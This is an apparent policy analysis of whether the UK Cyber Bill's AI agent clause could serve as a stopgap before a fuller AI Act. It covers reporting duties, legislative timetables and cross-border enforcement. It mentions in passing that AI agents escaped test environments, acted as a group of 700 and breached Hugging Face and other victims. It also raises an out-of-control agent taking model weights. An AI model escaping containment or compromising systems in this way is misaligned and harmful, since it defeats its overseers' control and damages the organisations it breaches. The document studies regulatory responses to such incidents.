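| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, to the Information Commission and the National Cyber Security Centre, in 24 and 72 hours | No | Probably, but perhaps only to Hugging Face | Probably not | Interpretation, plus regulations defining an AI agent |
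| Anthropic's three breaches | Victims in regulated sectors, to their regulator and the centre, in 24 and 72 hours of noticing, if the impact was significant | No | Probably, where the victim is regulated | Probably not | Interpretation, plus regulations on agents and notice |
| AISI's tests | A regulated website owner, on the same terms, if systems behind its service were compromised | No | Possibly to the website owner, not to AISI | Probably not | Interpretation, plus regulations on agents and expert review |
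| DWP | Nobody under the Bill. DWP to the ICO in 72 hours, if there was a serious breach of personal data | No | No | Yes, the attackers | Mostly settled law, but facts still under investigation |
| Stolen weights | The data centre's operator, to Ofcom and the centre, in 24 and 72 hours, if its own service was compromised | No, unless the weights counted as personal data or were behind a regulated service | No, unless an agent out of control took them | Yes, the thief | Settled on the offence, interpretation on reporting |
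| Dangerous internal model | Nobody | No | No | No | Mostly settled law |

The settled answers come from the wording of laws already in force. But no court has decided how the Computer Misuse Act applies to an autonomous agent, so the answer in the first three cases can be no firmer than "probably not".

Other answers depend on regulations that ministers had not made by early December. The definition of an AI agent in those regulations might not cover a group of 700 agents acting together, for example, if it described an agent as a single system with one user. The government could also require a regulated company to keep records of its tests, which would have helped anyone investigating the breaches that Anthropic found months later.

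More of these answers depend on whether selling access to a model is a cloud service than on any other question of interpretation. If it is, OpenAI and Anthropic could already be regulated persons when they sell that access in Britain, and inspectors using the AI agent clause might be able to demand their records about Hugging Face and the three other victims. Their duty to report would change less, because the agents escaped from test environments and did not disrupt the services the companies sell. If Baroness Kidron moved her probing amendment on AI products, the minister's answer to the cloud service question should be in the Lords Hansard for 1 or 3 September.

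## Whether a stopgap would arrive in time and be enforced

Even if the Cyber Bill became law before Christmas 2026, the AI agent clause would not bind anyone until ministers had consulted industry and defined an AI agent in regulations. The case for a stopgap depends on this still being much quicker than passing an AI Act, and on regulators enforcing the new rules.

### The Cyber Bill's calendar

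The early dates below come from Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, and from Westminster Brief's list of the Bill's stages. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) gives the date the Commons sent the Bill to the Lords.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2024 | King's Speech announces the Bill |
| 1 April 2025 | Government publishes a policy statement |
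| 12 November 2025 | Ministers introduce the Bill in the Commons |
| 6 January 2026 | Commons second reading |
| 16–17 June 2026 | Commons passes the Bill and sends it to the Lords |
| 14 July 2026 | Lords second reading |
| 1 September 2026 | Lords committee stage begins |
| 26 October 2026 | Lords agree to the AI agent clause |
| 24 November 2026 | Commons considers the Lords' amendments |
| Early December 2026 | Bill still not law |

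Ministers took almost 16 months to prepare the Bill, and by early December Parliament had spent almost 13 months on it. The AI agent clause went from the government's first draft to the Commons in only five weeks, largely because it left the difficult decisions to regulations.

Those regulations will take much longer. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that some provisions start on the day of Royal Assent or two months later, but the security measures and incident notification rules have to wait for consultation and secondary legislation. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government also planned to consult on technical thresholds. The compliance website ComplianceHub doesn't expect the Bill to have much practical effect until around 2028, and Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons has described a timetable that runs into 2029.

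Earlier technology laws suggest how quickly ministers could act if they wanted to. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 received Royal Assent in November 2021, and its main regulations took effect ten and a half months later. Ministers had published a draft of them while the bill was in Parliament. For both the product security law for smart devices and the Online Safety Act 2023, the first duties took effect almost 17 months after Royal Assent. If the Cyber Bill receives Royal Assent in January 2027, the same intervals would bring regulations on AI agents into force between December 2027 and June 2028.

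That may be too late for the next wave of attacks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told BBC Newsnight he expected a "large, large number of hacking incidents" in 2027, some of them extremely severe. This is one person's forecast, but if frontier capabilities kept growing at the pace AISI has measured, they would double four or five times by June 2028.

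Without waiting for the Bill, the Information Commission could publish guidance now on whether it thinks selling access to a model is a cloud service under the existing Regulations. Developers could challenge that view in court, but they would at least know the regulator's position.

### A calendar for an AI Act

The Online Safety Act, which makes internet platforms protect their users from illegal and harmful content, is the closest British precedent for a large new law on technology companies. The government published a white paper in April 2019 and a draft bill in May 2021, then introduced the bill in Parliament in March 2022. It became law in October 2023. The first main duties, on illegal content, took effect in March 2025, almost six years after the white paper.

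The EU was slightly faster with its AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Duties on general-purpose models applied a year later, 51 months after the proposal, and the Commission could not impose fines for breaches until a year after that.

A British law on frontier AI would probably take less time than either precedent. The Online Safety Bill covered thousands of services and raised hard questions about free speech. The EU's original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them after ChatGPT became popular. British ministers could write a much shorter bill and borrow definitions from the EU and California. But they would still have to choose a regulator and decide how much risk to allow, and they had not yet published their promised consultation.

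Britain also has a deadline that the EU did not have. Parliament must dissolve by 9 July 2029 for a general election, and any bill not passed by then is lost.

The next table estimates the time a stopgap would save. All three cases assume that the Cyber Bill receives Royal Assent in January 2027.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations on AI agents take effect | December 2027 | June 2028 | July 2029 |
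| Ministers introduce an AI bill | June 2027 | January 2028 | January 2030 |
| AI bill becomes law | June 2028 | March 2029 | August 2031 |
| Its first duties take effect | May 2029 | August 2030 | January 2033 |
| Months saved by the stopgap | 17 | 26 | 42 |

In the fast case, an AI bill spends a year in Parliament, and ministers then make regulations about as quickly as they did for telecoms. In the middle case, ministers draft the bill during 2027, Parliament takes as long over it as over the Cyber Bill (14 months, if that passes in January), and the duties follow 17 months later. In the slow case, regulations under the Cyber Bill arrive in 2029, as Dowden's timetable would allow, and no AI bill passes before the election. The next government then introduces one, which takes as long as the Online Safety Act did.

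The middle case is the most plausible if ministers are serious about an AI bill, so a stopgap would probably save about two years. But ministers would have to start preparing the AI bill soon. If they began only after a King's Speech in late 2027 and took 16 months, as they did for the Cyber Bill, they would introduce it in about March 2029. That would leave Parliament at most four months to consider it, making the slow case more likely.

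Whether the stopgap would arrive in time also depends on the government's priorities. If it prioritised an AI bill and left the Cyber Bill's regulations until July 2029, the AI Act's first duties would take effect two months before the stopgap.

The stopgap saves time only on the duties that the AI agent clause creates, which do not include assessing catastrophic risks or submitting a model for testing before release.

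### How the existing rules have worked

The government reviewed the NIS Regulations in 2020 and 2022, and its *Summary of the Bill* draws on both reviews. The 2020 review found that organisations were improving their security but that it was too early to judge the long-term effect. The 2022 review found that just over half of operators of essential services had updated or strengthened their policies and processes since 2018. This is a modest result for a binding law after four years, though some of the remaining operators may already have had good security.

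Regulators' knowledge of incidents was worse. The twelve regulators received 22 reports in 2021, an average of fewer than two each. The National Cyber Security Centre handled 777 incidents in the year to August 2021. Many of those were at organisations outside the Regulations, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is still very large. The Bill's wider reporting duties should narrow it.

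It is harder to say how often regulators inspect or punish anyone. There is no widely known case of a fine under the Regulations, and the government does not appear to publish annual totals of inspections or penalties. Regulators have some reason to keep details private, since naming a water company with weak security could help an attacker. The two reviews are the best source of early figures, and freedom of information requests to each regulator could produce newer ones.

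Regulators may still be acting when they issue no fines. They commonly ask an operator to assess itself against the Cyber Assessment Framework, a set of 14 principles from the National Cyber Security Centre, and then agree improvements with the operator. The centre added more on AI-related risks to the framework in 2025. This cooperative approach suits a water company that wants to cooperate and will still be under the same regulator in ten years. It would work less well with a developer that disputed whether the rules applied to it.

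Peers and lawyers disagree about whether the regulators have the skills for more work. Lord Birt called it "frankly, preposterous" to expect twelve sector regulators to keep up with cyber threats. Stuart Davey of Pinsent Masons replied that most of them had built cyber teams that understood their sectors over the previous eight years, though "to varying degrees". He added that a single regulator could be overloaded with reports. Neither gave staff numbers. Davey's argument is sound for power stations, but experience with them does not teach a regulator how to examine an AI agent.

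The Information Commission would supervise cloud providers, and so perhaps AI developers. Its workload is about to grow sharply. The government estimated in 2025 that the Bill would bring between 900 and 1,100 managed service providers under its supervision. *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, by the aerospace and defence trade body ADS, notes that regulators would have to show how they spent the fees they collected for this work. Those fees can pay for more inspectors, but people who understand frontier models can usually earn far more at a developer.

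The Commission's predecessor, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined large IT suppliers for poor security under data protection law. In March 2025 it fined Advanced, a software supplier to the NHS, £3.07 million over a ransomware attack in August 2022. In October 2025 it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a breach in March 2023. Both fines came about 31 months after the attacks. If an AI developer broke a new cyber duty in June 2028 and the Commission took as long, it would impose the fine around January 2031. A regulator can order a company to fix a fault much sooner than it can impose a fine, and for a dangerous agent the order would matter more than the fine.

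### Reaching a developer abroad

All this enforcement was against companies with offices and bank accounts in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices too, but a smaller developer in California might sell to British hospitals over the internet without any staff or property in the UK.

If the rules covered that developer as a cloud provider, it would have to nominate a UK representative. The Information Commission could then contact the representative, but probably couldn't fine it in the developer's place. In 2021 the High Court held that a company's UK representative under data protection law was not liable for the company's breaches, and a judge might well take the same view of the cyber rules.

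The Commission could then send the developer an *information notice*, a legal demand for documents or answers. If the developer ignored it, the Commission could impose a fine and ask a British court to enforce the debt. But American courts generally refuse to collect other countries' fines, so the developer could refuse to pay as long as it kept its money in the United States.

The Clearview AI case shows how long such a dispute can last. Clearview, an American company, had collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet to build a search tool for police forces. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in the UK. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 a tribunal overturned the fine and the order. The tribunal held that UK data protection law did not apply to Clearview's work because its customers by then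 were law enforcement and national security bodies outside the UK.

The regulator then appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal decided that UK law did apply. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider the rest of Clearview's appeal, so almost three and a half years after the fine, no tribunal had finally decided whether Clearview had to pay it. Readers can check the tribunals' published decisions for later developments.

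The regulator's win in the Upper Tribunal makes it harder for a foreign company to escape British law by pointing to its foreign government customers. The Cyber Bill also states that it applies to providers established abroad, which should prevent some disputes over whether British law applies. But a developer could still spend years disputing whether model access is a cloud service or its software is an AI agent. If ministers define these terms clearly, developers will have fewer grounds for appeal.

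Ofcom had similar trouble with 4chan, an American internet forum. In October 2025 it fined the company £20,000 for ignoring information requests under the Online Safety Act, with a further daily penalty if it continued to refuse. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay, and the company had already sued Ofcom in an American court. In serious cases, the Act lets Ofcom go further and ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers stop serving a website. The Cyber Bill appears to have no equivalent for ordinary breaches, though ministers could use its national security powers in an emergency.

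Enforcing the law against Clearview or 4chan is harder than enforcing it against a leading AI developer, because neither depends on large British customers. A developer that sells to banks, hospitals and government departments has much more to lose. Those customers also owe it money, and a court can sometimes order a British company that owes money to the losing side of a case to pay the winner directly. A regulator might collect a fine this way without help from courts in California.

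Customers can also apply pressure before anything goes wrong. A regulator could forbid a water company from giving an agent access to its pumps unless the developer supplies test results and promises to report faults. Even companies outside the Bill are likely to face new demands from customers and insurers, according to Mondaq. However, Miller says most businesses still check their suppliers only once a year, with a questionnaire, and he does not expect the Bill to change this. One water company also has little power over a developer with millions of customers. Regulators could help by agreeing a standard set of questions, so that a developer would have to give the same answers to every essential service.

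Such pressure works only if customers can buy from someone else, and Britain has few alternatives of its own. In June, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have made the government publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to a debate summary on the MP Valerie Vaz's website. Ministers would have had to explain which services could not operate without a foreign supplier. A regulator would need to know that before telling a hospital to stop using a model.

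### Whether a stopgap leads to a fuller law

Earlier technology laws give some support to the fear that a stopgap will make Parliament lose interest in an AI Act, but one of them was an interim law that led directly to a full one.

In July 2014 Parliament passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act within four days, after a European court ruling put at risk the rules that made phone and internet companies keep records for the police. Passing the Act so quickly led to legal problems, and the High Court found part of it unlawful a year later. Because the Act expired at the end of 2016 and required an independent review of the wider law, ministers had to return with a fuller law. The Investigatory Powers Act received Royal Assent a month before the deadline, less than two and a half years after the stopgap passed.

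Interim rules for video-sharing platforms lasted longer, from November 2020 to July 2025. Ofcom used them to supervise platforms based in the UK, including TikTok, and ministers intended the Online Safety Act to replace them. They did not cover YouTube because it was not based in the UK. The interim rules did not stop Parliament from passing the wider Act, and they gave Ofcom useful practice, including fining TikTok £1.875 million in 2024 for supplying inaccurate information.

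Voluntary rules can take just as long to become law. In October 2018, the government published a code of 13 guidelines for the security of smart devices. A European standard followed, and three of the guidelines became the basis for legal duties in April 2024. The voluntary code on AI security also has 13 principles and a European standard. If it took the same five and a half years, its first principles would become law in July 2030.

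The history of the NIS Regulations is the best support for the critics. Ministers had decided by November 2022 to extend the regulations to managed service providers, but they did not introduce a bill for another three years. Essential services already had some rules, and the government had no binding deadline for replacing them.

But waiting for a complete law can be worse. The Digital Economy Act 2017 provided for age checks on pornography websites. Ministers abandoned the scheme in October 2019, saying that their planned law on online harms would deal with the problem, and equivalent checks did not become compulsory until July 2025. Keeping the narrow measure might have given children some protection several years earlier. Waiting for an AI Act instead of using the Cyber Bill carries a similar risk.

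These cases do not show that interim rules generally prevent full ones, but there are only a few of them, and it is easier to find a stopgap that led to a law than a law that ministers never wrote because they already had a stopgap. The next serious incident may have the most influence on whether full rules follow. Miller writes that people widely see the attack on Hugging Face as the reason for the AI agent clause, which the government tabled three months later. If investigators publish what they find under the clause, MPs will have better evidence for demanding duties on developers, but if they keep it confidential, ministers will find it easier to claim that the clause is enough.

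Ministers now have more measures to cite. According to 10 Downing Street, the Budget allocated £500 million to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and a National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December. But Narayan, a minister, told MPs in October that the government could not rely on developers alone to assess and control the dangers of their own models. That will make it hard for him to argue that a clause which may not cover those companies is a complete answer.

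The government has not announced an expiry date for the AI agent clause, although the 2014 Act suggests that one would help. It is probably too late to add one to the Bill, but ministers could write one into the regulations. The date would need to be late enough for an AI Act to take over. In the middle case, rules that lapsed in January 2030 would end seven months before an AI Act's first duties began. Parliament could avoid this gap by letting ministers extend the rules once, for a year, if an AI bill had already passed.
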